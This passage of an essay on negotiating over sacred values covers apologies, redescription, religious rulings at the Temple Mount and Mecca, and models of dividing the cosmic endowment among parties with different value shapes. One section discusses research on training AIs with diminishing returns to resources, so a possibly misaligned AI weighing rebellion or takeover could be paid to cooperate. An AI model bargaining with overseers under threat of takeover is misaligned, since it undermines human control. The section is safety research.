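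Apologies can also backfire. US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld apologised for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq but blamed a few wayward soldiers, and many Arabs and Muslims dismissed the apology as insincere. Japan's apologies for its wartime atrocities lost much of their effect in China when Japan's prime minister visited a shrine that honours convicted war criminals. A leader may lose support at home even after a well-judged apology. Atran and Axelrod wonder whether this happened to Ehud Barak, who had been ready to express regret for the suffering of Palestinian refugees.

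Atran and Axelrod chose these cases to illustrate their advice, so the cases don't show how often gestures work. Japan's surrender in 1945 is the hardest to interpret because the United States made its gesture after two atomic bombings and a Soviet declaration of war. It had demanded "unconditional surrender" and then let the Emperor keep his title, which Atran and Axelrod count as a successful reframing.

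### Describing the exchange differently

Redescription changes only what people think they are trading. Tetlock reported that recasting a taboo tradeoff as routine or tragic often works. In *From the Commercial to the Communal*, McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012) tested a related redescription, in which an organisation justifies a businesslike practice by appealing to the good of the community.

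In one experiment, 101 students read that Catholic churches in the United States had too few priests to say all the Masses people requested, and were sending some requests to India along with part of the donation. The group that read nothing more reported distress averaging 4.00 on a seven-point scale. A second group also read that the Church was simply matching supply with demand, and averaged 3.78, not significantly different from the first. A third group instead read that everyone belongs to God's community and that God doesn't mind who says the Mass, and averaged 2.81.

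Later experiments compared communal with commercial reasons in other settings. For the price rises, the communal reason was that the company needed money to develop products that benefit everyone, and the commercial reason was profit. Average distress was as follows:

| What participants judged | Communal reason | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sending Masses to India, while remembering an easy number | 3.08 | 3.69 |
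| The same, while remembering a hard number | 2.63 | 4.13 |
| A price rise for a medicine | 4.61 | 5.56 |
| A price rise for software | 4.53 | 4.53 |
| A price rise for a cholesterol drug | 3.47 | 4.53 |
| A price rise for a wrinkle drug | 2.95 | 3.00 |

The communal reason helped only where people thought communal rules should apply. It helped most when people had to remember a difficult number, which left them less attention for judging the reason.

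The last experiment is more worrying for a mediator. Before 158 adults judged the price of the medicine, some planned how to persuade a busy friend to give up a weekend to help with a work task, and the others planned how to avoid disturbing a guest. The communal reason produced less distress than the commercial one among those who had thought about the guest (4.97 against 5.86), but not among those who had thought about persuading a friend (5.29 against 5.21). If a few minutes of thinking about persuasion can remove the advantage, redescription is unlikely to help much when people already suspect an enemy's motives. A pilot study also suggests that redescription has limits, since the religious justification reassured regular or occasional churchgoers more than people who rarely or never went.

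The pricing experiments also changed how the money would be used, not just the description, and someone could reasonably prefer that it go to research rather than to investors. The experiment with the Masses avoids this problem because the money went to the same place whatever the students read.

States use redescription too. Saudi law kept Jews out of the country, but during the first Gulf War the kingdom needed American troops, some of whom were Jewish. Sosis recounts that these soldiers exchanged their Jewish identity tags for ones that read "Protestant B". The Saudis could then let them in without openly waiving the law.

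The same flexibility can weaken prohibitions that most people would want to keep. Dolan (2013) argues in *Unthinkable and Tragic* that a taboo on a weapon can stop restraining a decision maker when it conflicts with another norm, using the American general George Marshall as a case. Decision makers find it easier to consider using a forbidden weapon once they see the choice as a tragic one between duties.

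### The rabbis' ruling of 1967

A religious authority can go further than a mediator who offers a new description, because believers may accept its ruling as what their religion requires. Hassner counts two such rulings as successes, one in Jerusalem in 1967 and one in Mecca in 1979.

When Israel captured the Temple Mount, its leaders feared that holding the site would turn their conflict with the Arab states into one with the whole Muslim world, as +972 Magazine describes. Barring Jews from praying there to placate Muslims would have looked like a concession over the holiest place in Judaism. The Chief Rabbinate, the state's official religious authority for Jews, gave a reason for keeping Jews from praying there that conceded nothing to Muslims.

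Within hours of the capture, Israel Radio broadcast a warning from the Chief Rabbinate not to enter. Its council met on 10 June, the last day of the war, and passed without changes a statement that Rabbi Bezalel Zolti had drafted beforehand. Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs' *The Political Role of the Israeli Chief Rabbinate in the Temple Mount* sets out the reasoning:

- God's presence never left the spot where the Temple stood.
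- Jews may not enter that spot in a state of ritual impurity, and the rite that would purify them needs the ashes of a red heifer, which nobody has.
- The penalty for entering is death by the decree of heaven.
- Nobody knew exactly where on the platform the Temple had stood.
- Jews must therefore stay off the entire platform until the Temple is rebuilt.

According to Inbari's *Israeli Chief Rabbinate and the Temple Mount Dilemma*, Rabbi Chaim David Halevy wanted to leave the question to local rabbis, but the council overruled him. About 300 leading rabbis then signed in support of the ban.

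The army's chief rabbi, Shlomo Goren, opposed them. He argued that the Temple had covered only a small part of the platform and that Jews should pray on the rest, partly to weaken the Muslim claim. That summer he led a prayer service on the Mount and announced another for Yom Kippur, but the defence minister and the chief of staff stopped it. Goren became a chief rabbi himself in 1972 and put his case to the council in 1976. The council dropped the matter by telling him to publish his measurements first. In 1997 it reaffirmed the ban for the third time.

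The ruling let observant Jews stay away out of reverence. Orthodox Jews were the people most likely to want to pray there, and most of them obeyed. The ruling also gave politicians a religious justification for not allowing Jewish prayer on the Mount. When Goren asked Menachem Begin, by then prime minister, why Jews couldn't pray there, Begin replied "because the rabbis forbid it", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Temple Mount*.

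It is harder to say how much the ruling achieved by itself. The rabbis were applying a centuries-old ban, so they didn't have to persuade anyone of a new doctrine. The government wanted the same result, and its religious affairs minister had warned both chief rabbis of the political dangers of letting Jews pray there. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs reports that the Supreme Court also backed the state's restrictions on Jewish prayer for the sake of public order. The ruling settled only who would worship at the site. Harkov reports in *New research shows 1967-era chief rabbis called for Israel to control Temple* that the same chief rabbis called for Israel to keep control of it.

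Chief Rabbi Kalman Ber has restated the ban, but obedience to it has weakened. The Israeli news agency TPS-IL reports that a growing number of rabbis now encourage visits to parts of the platform, using much the same argument as Goren. Because the ban rests partly on not knowing where the Temple stood, anyone who claims to know can challenge it.

### Permission to fight in Mecca

On 20 November 1979 several hundred armed extremists led by Juhayman al-Otaybi seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca, Islam's holiest site, and proclaimed one of their members the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect before the end of the world. According to Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Middle Eastern history*, the Saudi government first sent in about 100 troops, and the rebels shot them down. The government needed permission from the *ulama*, the kingdom's senior religious scholars, to launch a larger assault,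 because Islamic law forbids fighting in the sanctuary.

The scholars had some sympathy for Otaybi's followers, who seemed pious and old-fashioned. But the scholars found a legal basis for using force in a Quranic verse that forbids fighting at the Sacred Mosque unless the enemy fights there first. Government forces then retook the mosque, ending the siege on 4 December.

The scholars ruled that the law protecting the mosque already allowed for this case, so the government could storm it without profaning it. They didn't weigh the mosque's holiness against the safety of the state. Hassner's *Islamic just war theory and the challenge of sacred space in Iraq* takes this as a precedent for armies that have to fight around mosques, and advises them to work with clerics who can interpret the restrictions.

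Mecca is a weaker precedent for a dispute between two faiths, because the rebels and the government were both Muslim and the government wanted to recover the whole site, not share it. Feierstein (2019), in *Traces of the 1979 assault on the Grand Mosque*, writes that the attack pushed Muslims in a far more conservative direction, and some accounts suggest that the scholars gained influence in return for their ruling. If they did, the Saudi rulers made a concession to get the ruling, but nobody had to say what the mosque was worth.

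### Whose ruling counts

Hassner thinks only some clerics can do this. In *War on Sacred Grounds*, he describes the leaders who have founded new religious centres as charismatic and well versed in religious law, and adds that their success depends on the community of believers and its political elite. Under such conditions, people may even accept a substitute for a holy place, as many Christians accepted Rome when the Muslim conquest made pilgrimage to Jerusalem dangerous. Hassner credits the outcome in Mecca to the close relations between the scholars and the ruling dynasty.

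Goren had the learning and eventually the office, but he had lost credibility with other experts in religious law over a disputed conversion case. The nineteenth-century Saudi ruler 'Abd Allah had a similar problem when he wanted Ottoman military help after losing power to his brother. He found a scholar willing to declare it lawful, but most other scholars declared the ruling wrong (Al Fahad, 2004, *From Exclusivism to Accommodation*). A ruling may carry little weight if the authority's peers can see that it was made to suit someone's needs.

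Kono objects to relying on religious authorities at all. Somebody has to decide who counts as one, and Kono asks whether the Mormon church, for example, should have a seat at Middle East peace talks. Disputes over holy places also harm people who don't share the faith, and it is unclear why clerics should shape the outcome for them. Clerics may even make matters worse, since a Muslim leader who sincerely believes that no Jewish temple ever stood on the Mount has little reason to make concessions there. Following the philosopher John Rawls, Kono would have the parties argue from reasons everyone could reasonably accept and keep purely religious claims out of the negotiation.

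Clerics can inflame a conflict, as the rabbis who now encourage visits to the Temple Mount show. But under Kono's alternative, believers would have to leave out the reasons they care about most, and those who refuse could still reject the settlement afterwards. The point about nonbelievers seems stronger, because a cleric can tell believers what their faith permits, but the ruling gives other citizens no reason to accept the result.

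### What each method needs from the holder

A ruling works only on someone who accepts the authority behind it and whose value leaves room for interpretation. Religious values often do. The anthropologist Roy Rappaport, whose work Sosis uses, argued that the most durable religious claims are the least specific about material things. The principle stays fixed while its application changes. For example, Jews still keep the commandment to honour the Sabbath, but the penalty for breaking it in biblical times was death, and in Jerusalem today they argue about whether one may drive.

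Symbolic concessions work only if the holder of a sacred value cares about recognition. Redescribing an exchange works only if the holder responds to how it is described and doesn't suspect the motive behind the description. A holder can exchange one sacred value for another only if they have more than one or can postpone one.

None of this research tested an agent whose aim is fixed and fully specified, so what follows is inference. Suppose an agent wanted only that one precisely mapped valley stay free of buildings for ever. No authority could reinterpret the aim, because the map leaves no ambiguity, and describing a building differently would not remove it from the valley. An apology would matter only as evidence of what people planned to build. The agent would also have no second sacred value to exchange for the first. An agent with two such aims could trade one against the other, but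 only on terms that its aims already allowed.

Such an agent could, however, consider an offer of money without taking offence, as could someone with a strict ranking of goods. If its aim permitted, it could accept payment for access to the valley's edge and spend the money on guards for the rest. If its aim were fixed but vague, such as keeping the valley "unspoiled", an interpreter the agent accepted might still find a reading that allowed a settlement.

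## Which values would accept a share of the cosmos

Whether a party would accept a share of the cosmic endowment depends less on how stubborn it is than on how much of what it wants a share can provide. A party that wants one valley to stay free of buildings forever will never compromise about that valley, but it can let others have the rest of the universe. A party that wants as many happy minds as possible would trade away any valley for enough in return, but it can always use another galaxy.

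### Satisfaction as a function of the share

Let x be the fraction of the endowment that a party controls, and let u be its satisfaction, from 0 if it gets nothing it wants to 1 if it gets everything. Four shapes cover most of the cases that matter for bargaining:

- Satiable: u rises to 1 at some small share and then stays flat. For a party sated at 1%, u = 100x up to x = 0.01, and u = 1 from there on. Someone who wants a single immortal copy of herself needs far less than that.
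- Linear: u = x. Total utilitarians are the usual example, since they think a second galaxy of happy people adds as much as the first.
- Increasing returns: u = x², so half the endowment is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. Tomasik imagines an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size and so wants to build one enormous brain.
- Threshold: u = 0 below some minimum share and u = 1 at or above it. A party might want a single structure that takes 90% of all matter to build, and have no use for half of one.

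For now, assume that all resources are equally useful and that neither party cares what the other does with its share. (Some aims concern what happens everywhere, and no share can satisfy those.) Assume also that a 50% chance of full satisfaction counts as 0.5. If two parties are equally likely to win a race for everything, they can compare a division with a coin toss:

| The two parties | Division | Satisfaction from the division | Expected satisfaction from a coin toss |
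|---|---|---|---|
| One sated at 1%, one linear | 1% and 99% | 1 and 0.99 | 0.5 each |
| Both linear | 50% each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Both with u = x² | 50% each | 0.25 each | 0.5 each |
| Both need 90% | 50% each | 0 each | 0.5 each |

Giving 1% to the satiable party and 99% to the linear one would get both nearly everything they want, but they won't necessarily settle on that split. The satiable party expects a utility of 0.5 from the race, and because it needs so little, half a percent of the endowment would give it that much. If the linear party can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as B did in Powell's game, it will offer barely more than half a percent and leave the satiable party half satisfied.

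For two linear parties with different goals, their satisfactions always add up to 1, so one party's gain is the other's loss. In Tomasik's example, a paperclip maximizer is twice as powerful as a staple maximizer, and neither cares whether they split the resources two to one or race for all of them at odds of two to one. Only the losses from racing give them a reason to make a deal.

For the two parties with u = x², no split is as good as the coin toss. Suppose they would otherwise fight, and fighting destroys a fraction d of the resources. Each has an expected utility of 0.5(1 − d)² from fighting, and needs a share of about 0.71(1 − d) to do as well peacefully. Two shares of that size fit into the whole only if d is at least 29%. If war destroys less than that, then whatever division they choose, at least one party would do better by fighting, even though the resources are perfectly divisible.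 The parties could still agree to toss a coin, if the loser could be relied on to accept the result.

Two parties that each need 90% can agree only on a lottery. They have a strong reason to hold one, because a war that destroyed more than a tenth of the endowment would leave even the winner with too little. But thresholds prevent a satisfactory split only when the minimums add up to more than the whole. Two parties that each need 40% can both have it, with a fifth left over.

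### Greedy but not stubborn

A linear party would trade any galaxy it owns for slightly more than one equally useful galaxy elsewhere. It takes no offence at being asked, so it is easier to negotiate with than its wanting everything may suggest. However, two linear parties with different goals have nothing good to offer each other, because whichever one gives up a galaxy loses as much as the other gains.

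The absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza grew angrier when a deal included money, whereas two parties whose values are linear in resources might never find a deal that benefits both, and so would have none to reject.

A sacred value can also demand very little. A faith that will never sell its shrine may want nothing else. Such a faith would be satiable, and a linear party could let it keep the shrine while giving up almost nothing.

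### Tomasik's case for compromise

In Tomasik's example of the deep ecologists and animal welfarists, a deal worth 60 to each side is better than a 50% chance of 100. Both sides have diminishing returns, meaning each can secure what it cares about most before turning to lesser concerns. On a graph with one side's satisfaction on each axis, the possible deals then form a curve that bulges outwards beyond the straight line of results a lottery can achieve.

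Tomasik also works through a case with unequal power. The ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, so without a deal they expect 80 and the welfarists expect 20. If a deal gives the welfarists W, the ecologists can get at most 100 − W²/100. A standard method, proposed by John Nash, is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. That gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists 34. The ecologists still get much more, but the welfarists gain more from the deal. The curve is only an illustration, and a flatter one would leave less to gain.

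The gains from a deal are largest for people who want very little. If a million equally matched people each want one immortal copy of themselves, each has a one-in-a-million chance of winning the race. If a deal that gives everyone a copy has a 90% chance of holding, each person's prospects improve 900,000-fold. Tomasik compares such deals to insurance, where both sides gain even if only one dislikes risk. A loss of a few million dollars matters to the customer but hardly to the insurer.

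If compromise is so beneficial, though, people should already be doing more of it. In 2008 Toby Ord suggested that charities for and against gun control could cancel out part of their budgets and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik hadn't heard of any organisation that arranged this. He suggests that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, that much of what the charities do may not cancel out, and that donors may want to show which side they are on. More capable negotiators might correct this overconfidence, but they couldn't help donors who value the contest itself.

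Tomasik also doubts that artificial minds could keep their goals unchanged for billions of years, so an early deal might later bind parties that no longer want what they were promised.

### When one use of resources serves two values

The satisfactions of two linear parties add up to 1 only if neither values what the other builds. Tomasik drops this assumption by imagining a staple with room for paperclips inside. Suppose the staple maximizer can fill its staples without making fewer of them, and that this yields half as many paperclips as using the same resources for paperclips alone. If it gets 40% of the resources instead of a third, its satisfaction rises from 0.33 to 0.4. The paperclip maximizer's satisfaction also rises, from 0.67 to 0.8, even though it has fewer resources.

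Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe such cases in general terms in the Forethought essay where the majority gets the Milky Way. They call two value systems resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even when the best use of those resources for one is nearly worthless to the other. Something that serves both values well is a hybrid good. For example, if hedonists care only about bliss and others care mainly about wisdom, both groups could agree on a society of beings who are very blissful and very wise. If that society gives each side 90% of the value it could have got by using everything its own way, both do better than under an equal split, which would give them 50%.

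Two equally powerful linear parties would therefore devote everything to a hybrid good only if it were more than half as good as the ideal for both sides. Forethought doubts that many such goods exist. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), which includes a chapter with Moorhouse on the same question, argues that the best way to use matter is probably so much better than the alternatives that the vast majority of uses are less than half as good, so a hybrid would have to be exceptional by two different standards.

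The evidence for this is limited. It includes a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next, which tells us little about all possible arrangements of matter. The argument also concerns typical uses, while negotiators would look for exceptional ones. Still, they would have few options with a party that wants one very specific experience repeated as many times as possible.

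Linear parties can also trade when they need different resources. In another of Tomasik's examples, one side needs stars to power simulations of flourishing lives and the other needs the iron and carbon in planets to make steel paperclips. Suppose each side would get 80% of its potential satisfaction from the resource it prefers and 20% from the other. Splitting both resources equally would give each side 50%, while giving one side all the stars and the other all the planets would give each 80%. The gain would shrink if technology made it easy to turn any kind of matter into whatever a party needs. Forethought adds that parties could trade if they differ in how they feel about unavoidable risks.

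Similar values are sometimes harder to reconcile than different ones. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but serve different gods, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because Claudia may not mind what the temples are for, while no act of worship can honour both gods exclusively. Forethought calls this the "narcissism of small differences". Similarity may also help, as it seems to among the churches that share the Holy Sepulchre, even though they all want the same few chapels.

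### Does a limit on value make it satiable?

Most people don't care about the twenty-billionth galaxy as much as the first, and many find the consequences of linear views absurd. On such a view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed utopia that never leaves the solar system. One response, which MacAskill discusses at length, is that value is bounded, so no future, however large, can be worth more than some fixed amount.

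A bounded value need not be satiable in practice, because the limit may apply to the universe as a whole. If there are many alien civilisations beyond our reach, anything we do adds only a little to the total, and a curve that levels off is almost straight over such a small range. Suppose the value of a universe is W/(W + 1), where W is the amount of good in it and our endowment could add one unit. Half the endowment would achieve about 67% of what the whole could if the universe contained nothing else, but 50.02% if it already contained 1,000 units. In the second case, a party with this value would bargain almost exactly as a linear party does.

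A value is more likely to be satiable if the limit applies to the difference that our own civilisation makes. Even then, MacAskill argues, it matters how good and bad are combined. Suppose they count separately and symmetrically, and one star system of utopia gets more than halfway to the upper limit. One star system of misery then gets more than halfway to the lower limit, and could spoil a civilisation of 10^22 stars. A party with this view is easy to satisfy with its own share but may care a great deal about what happens in everyone else's. Adding good and bad together before applying the limit avoids this problem, but then a tiny change in the balance can turn a worthless future into a near-perfect one.

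In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse defends more modest values, which he thinks are harder to defend than they look but "not totally doomed". Someone with such values might need only their "neck of the woods" to be as they want it and the rest of the future to avoid what they find morally repugnant. He also warns against reading too much into fractions of the best possible future. A linear party with 1% of the endowment has a satisfaction of only 0.01, but by Ord's count it has about 200 million galaxies, and the lives in them are no less real.

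A reader in the same thread goes further and questions whether we should aim at a near-perfect future at all. Most attempts are likely to fail by the series' own account, so the reader would rather look for reliable improvements that lead to a very good future. A party that took this advice might settle for a large, secure share, even if its underlying value were linear.

### Would wealth or reflection make values more linear?

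Most people want several things, some much easier to satisfy than others. Someone might get 99% of her satisfaction from a long, comfortable life that takes almost no resources by cosmic standards, and the remaining 1% in proportion to how many galaxies she owns. While she worries about securing that life, she will accept almost any deal that guarantees it. Once she has it, she has only galaxies left to bargain for, so she bargains like a linear party. Forethought makes this point about the timing of negotiations, and it is another reason to strike deals early.

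Some people hope that wealth will instead make everyone more generous, because people can satisfy their own wants more easily than they can run out of ways to help others. Forethought finds only weak support for this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn them $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. These figures suggest that people can become very rich without becoming much more altruistic. They don't show that billionaires' own wants are linear, since billionaires may save money because they have run out of things to buy.

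Selfish wants can also be linear. In his summary of the essay, Will MacAskill imagines people "collecting galaxies like stamps". Others might want more monuments than their rivals, and no division can satisfy two people who each want to be ahead of the other.

Surveys suggest that most people think their own wants are limited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would need for their absolutely ideal life. In 86% of the countries, most people said $10 million or less. But between 8% and 39%, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. According to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the options went up to $100 billion, and less than a quarter of participants chose that amount.

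Economists who disagreed pointed to American data from 1975 to 1991, in which new wants seemed to replace satisfied ones as people grew richer. Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reply that this conclusion relied on selected parts of the data. We can learn little from either dispute about how many galaxies people would want, because a person may need only $10 million for herself and still want to save as many lives as possible, and nobody can yet buy the things that might make people want more.

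Even if nearly everyone has limited wants, the few who don't could decide what happens to most of the endowment. If 99% of people are content with the Milky Way, that leaves all the other galaxies to the remaining 1%, who have the least to gain from trading with one another. People with unlimited wants in the 33-country survey also tended to value power and success, so they might be overrepresented among those who end up in control.

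Forethought also guesses that reflection with superintelligent advisers might lead more people to linear views. For example, someone with a bounded value might learn how large the universe is and realise that our endowment barely affects the total. Linear views are unusual today, and altruists are more likely than others to hold them. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If altruists were 1% of everyone, they would be 10% of the linear group, and for each of them there would still be nine others who wanted the galaxies for something else.

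Values with increasing returns seem less likely. Tomasik thinks agents with such values are rare but worth watching for. MacAskill calls the corresponding moral views very implausible, because they could justify accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster. He also describes how even classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, might have diminishing returns. If they hoped to create infinite value, they would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less to their chance of success.

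### Choosing the shape of an AI's values

Developers may be able to influence how an AI values resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have strongly diminishing returns to resources, in case their goals differ from what their developers intended. An AI that valued resources linearly and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half of it in return for cooperating, even if it fully trusted the offer. The proposed AI would value wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which levels off after a few hundred dollars.

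Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that people have a 51% chance of keeping their promise to pay it. An offer of about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day, would be enough for it to cooperate. With the same estimates, a linear AI would want about 98% of the universe, since 0.5/0.51 is about 0.98. But if either AI thought rebellion was more likely to succeed than people were to pay, no offer would be large enough.

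*Risk-Averse AIs* argues that a reflective AI need not give up a preference for a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe, even though the preference sounds foolish. The preference satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, so nobody can exploit the AI through a series of trades that each look good to it but together leave it worse off. If that is right, reflection doesn't have to make values linear, at least for an agent that starts out with this preference.

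Training an AI to have such a preference is a separate problem. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports early experiments in which the caution that language models learned from small gambles carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically large ones. Developers can't safely test this by giving an AI a real chance to take over, so they would have to rely on its behaviour in smaller or hypothetical gambles.

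## Aims that concern the whole universe

A universe-wide aim is an aim about what happens everywhere, so an agent cannot satisfy it by controlling only its own share of the universe. For example, if an agent wants every valley in the universe kept free of buildings, others can still build in the valleys it doesn't control. If it wanted only one valley kept free of buildings, controlling that valley would be enough.

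There are at least three kinds:

- A prohibition rules something out everywhere. An example is that nobody anywhere should be tortured.
- A requirement of uniformity asks for the same thing everywhere, such as one faith or one legal order.
- An aim for an average or a minimum concerns all places taken together, such as the highest average wellbeing or the best possible life for whoever is worst off.

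Suppose a party with one of these aims controls 10% of the endowment and runs it as it likes. A party that wants no torture anywhere still fails if anyone is tortured in the other 90%. A party that wants one faith everywhere has a threshold value with the threshold at 100%, so converting only its own tenth has no value to it. A party that wants to raise the welfare of the worst-off people can use its share to do so only if those people live there.

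Average wellbeing across the universe is a little easier for a party to raise from within its own share. Suppose the party controls a tenth of the universe, people are spread evenly, and wellbeing averages 100 in its share and 20 elsewhere. The overall average is then 28. The party could raise it to about 62 by having ten times as many people in its share, with wellbeing there still averaging 100, but this would do nothing for anyone outside it.

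### Rules about conduct

Many moral rules apply to everyone without being universe-wide aims. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, defends a view on which prohibitions such as "do not kill" govern acts and are not instructions to bring about a certain state of the world. Someone can fully obey "do not torture" without controlling any territory, even while people torture each other on a neighboring planet.

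In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney distinguishes a rule against an act from an aim to minimize it by asking whether you should commit one such act to prevent several others. Someone who follows a rule against torture won't torture one prisoner to stop five other tortures, but an agent that wants as little torture as possible in the universe will.

By this test, protected values such as those for forests look more like rules, which should make it easier for their holders to live beside people who disagree. But holders also tend to get angry when others break the rule, and someone can refuse to torture and also want nobody else to torture.

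### Sen's paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that even a mild interest in how other people live can conflict with leaving them free to decide for themselves. His example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that British prosecutors had tried to suppress as obscene. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

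Sen assumes that a liberal society lets each man decide whether he himself reads the book, and that it never picks an outcome if everyone prefers another one. Those two principles lead in a circle:

- Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and that is his decision. So nobody reading it beats Prude reading it.
- Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, and that is his decision. So Lewd reading it beats nobody reading it.
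- Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. So Prude reading it beats Lewd reading it.

Whatever the society chooses, it violates one of its own principles. Dividing territory doesn't avoid the problem. If Prude and Lewd each controlled a galaxy, Lewd's would have the book and Prude's would not, but both would prefer that Prude's galaxy had the book and Lewd's did not.

Prude and Lewd could make a moral trade by signing a contract in which Prude reads the book and Lewd promises not to. Sen replied that enforcing such a contract would mean policing what people read in private. Owners of galaxies would have the same difficulty if they traded promises about what happens inside their borders, and would need inspectors both sides trusted.

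### Buying a universal ban

A demand that covers the whole universe can still require only a small sacrifice from the other side. Suppose a prohibitionist holds 10% of all resources and cares only that nobody is tortured. The other side holds 90% and has linear values. It doesn't particularly want to torture anyone, but some of its projects would involve torture, and a complete ban would make every unit of resources worth a little less to it.

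Without a deal, the other side's satisfaction is 0.9. If the prohibitionist hands over its whole share in return for a ban, the other side controls the whole endowment, subject to the ban. The other side gains from this trade if the ban reduces the value it could get from the whole endowment by less than 10%, and is indifferent at exactly 10%. More generally, a party that wants only a ban has enough to trade for one if the ban reduces that value by no larger a fraction than the party's own share of the endowment.

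If the ban lowers the value of the other side's share by only 1%, the prohibitionist needs to hand over 0.91% of the endowment, because 0.9091 × 0.99 is 0.9. It keeps more than nine tenths of what it had. This matters because a prohibitionist who has given everything away can't detect or punish cheating. The prohibitionist might do better to use what it keeps to employ inspectors.

The cost depends on what the ban covers. Few goals need torture, so banning it should cost most parties very little. A ban on all suffering could cost much more, since it might rule out wild ecosystems and perhaps any society in which people take risks. A requirement of uniformity can be cheap too, if others can meet it without changing their plans much. A total utilitarian might let every happy mind say a short daily prayer to somebody else's god, in return for a few million galaxies. (A party known to pay well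 for a ban also gives others a reason to threaten what it abhors.)

### When each side's ideal is the other's horror

No such trade is possible if the other side values what the ban would remove. Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists could compromise because their aims were not exact opposites. If both aims were stricter, the ecologists would want untouched wilderness on every planet that can support it and would see any management of wild animals as desecration. The welfarists would want managed parks on those same planets and would see untouched wilderness as an atrocity.

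Suppose each side values the whole endowment at 1 if its own ideal fills it and −1 if the other's does, with shares valued in proportion. If each gets half, both score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Whenever one side gives up a galaxy, it loses exactly as much as the other gains, so no trade can benefit both. Avoiding war also produces none of the surplus that makes peace attractive in Powell's model. If each side has an even chance of winning and the war destroys a fifth of the resources, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0, the same as from an even split.

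If each side hates the other's ideal more than it loves its own, both may prefer the same war to dividing the galaxies, because the war leaves less for the other side to spoil. For example, if each scores the other's ideal at −3, an equal split is worth 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 to each, while the war is worth −0.8. But both would do better by leaving every galaxy empty, which is worth 0, or by filling them with something neither side minds. So a deal is possible, but only if each side gives up its own ideal.

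If one side insists that wilderness must exist somewhere and the other that it must exist nowhere, even that deal is impossible. Only one side can be satisfied, so the only compromise left is a lottery to decide which.

### When any risk counts

Most people who think torture must never happen also want other things. They may give preventing torture lexical priority over these, so that no amount of anything else makes up for any torture. That ranking is easy to apply when they know what each choice will lead to, but they almost never do. Someone might be tortured in any new colony they found, but refusing to found it also carries some risk of torture, since worse people might settle there instead.

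If any chance of a violation forbids an act, nearly every act is forbidden. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's description of people who must "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move" for fear of killing somebody. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, notes that if only a certain violation forbade an act, the prohibition would hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain. Huemer thinks the remaining option is a threshold of probability, below which one may weigh the risk against other goods.

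Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, show a problem with probability thresholds. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting him. You may shoot if he means to kill them but not if he is innocent, and you can't be sure which. Suppose you may shoot if the chance that he is innocent is under 5%, and that chance is 4%. On another mountain, another skier threatens ten other people, again with a 4% chance of innocence. You may shoot either skier, but you may not shoot both, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person would be nearly 8%.

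Ignoring risks below a threshold works even worse across a whole cosmic endowment. A civilisation might put the risk of torture in any one galaxy at one in a million and decide the risk is small enough to ignore. If it settles all 20 billion of Ord's galaxies on that basis, it should expect torture in about 20,000 of them.

It is also hard to say where a threshold should be. Tarsney tries to derive one from the principle that you shouldn't choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. In the simplest case, this gives a threshold of 50%. That may be about right for Tarsney's example, a half-remembered promise to help a friend paint her house, but it seems far too lax for torture.

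### Two attempts to repair the threshold

Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2017) argues that lexical rankings can work under risk if they draw more on decision theory. The proposal changes how the ranking works and then adds a threshold. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* illustrates the change with a doctor choosing between three drugs for a fatal disease. All of them cure it, but the first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second 1%, and the third far less than one in a million. If a death is infinitely bad, all three drugs are infinitely bad on average, so the theory gives no way to rank them.

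Lee-Stronach instead gives each outcome a list of scores and compares the lists the way a dictionary orders words. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), so headaches count only when two options are tied on deaths. On this ranking, the first drug scores (−0.2, 0) and the second (−0.01, 0), and the doctor has to choose the third.

The dictionary ordering alone still forbids a short drive to fetch painkillers for a friend, because the drive has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone. So Lee-Stronach brings back the threshold by also leaving out any outcome that is improbable enough.

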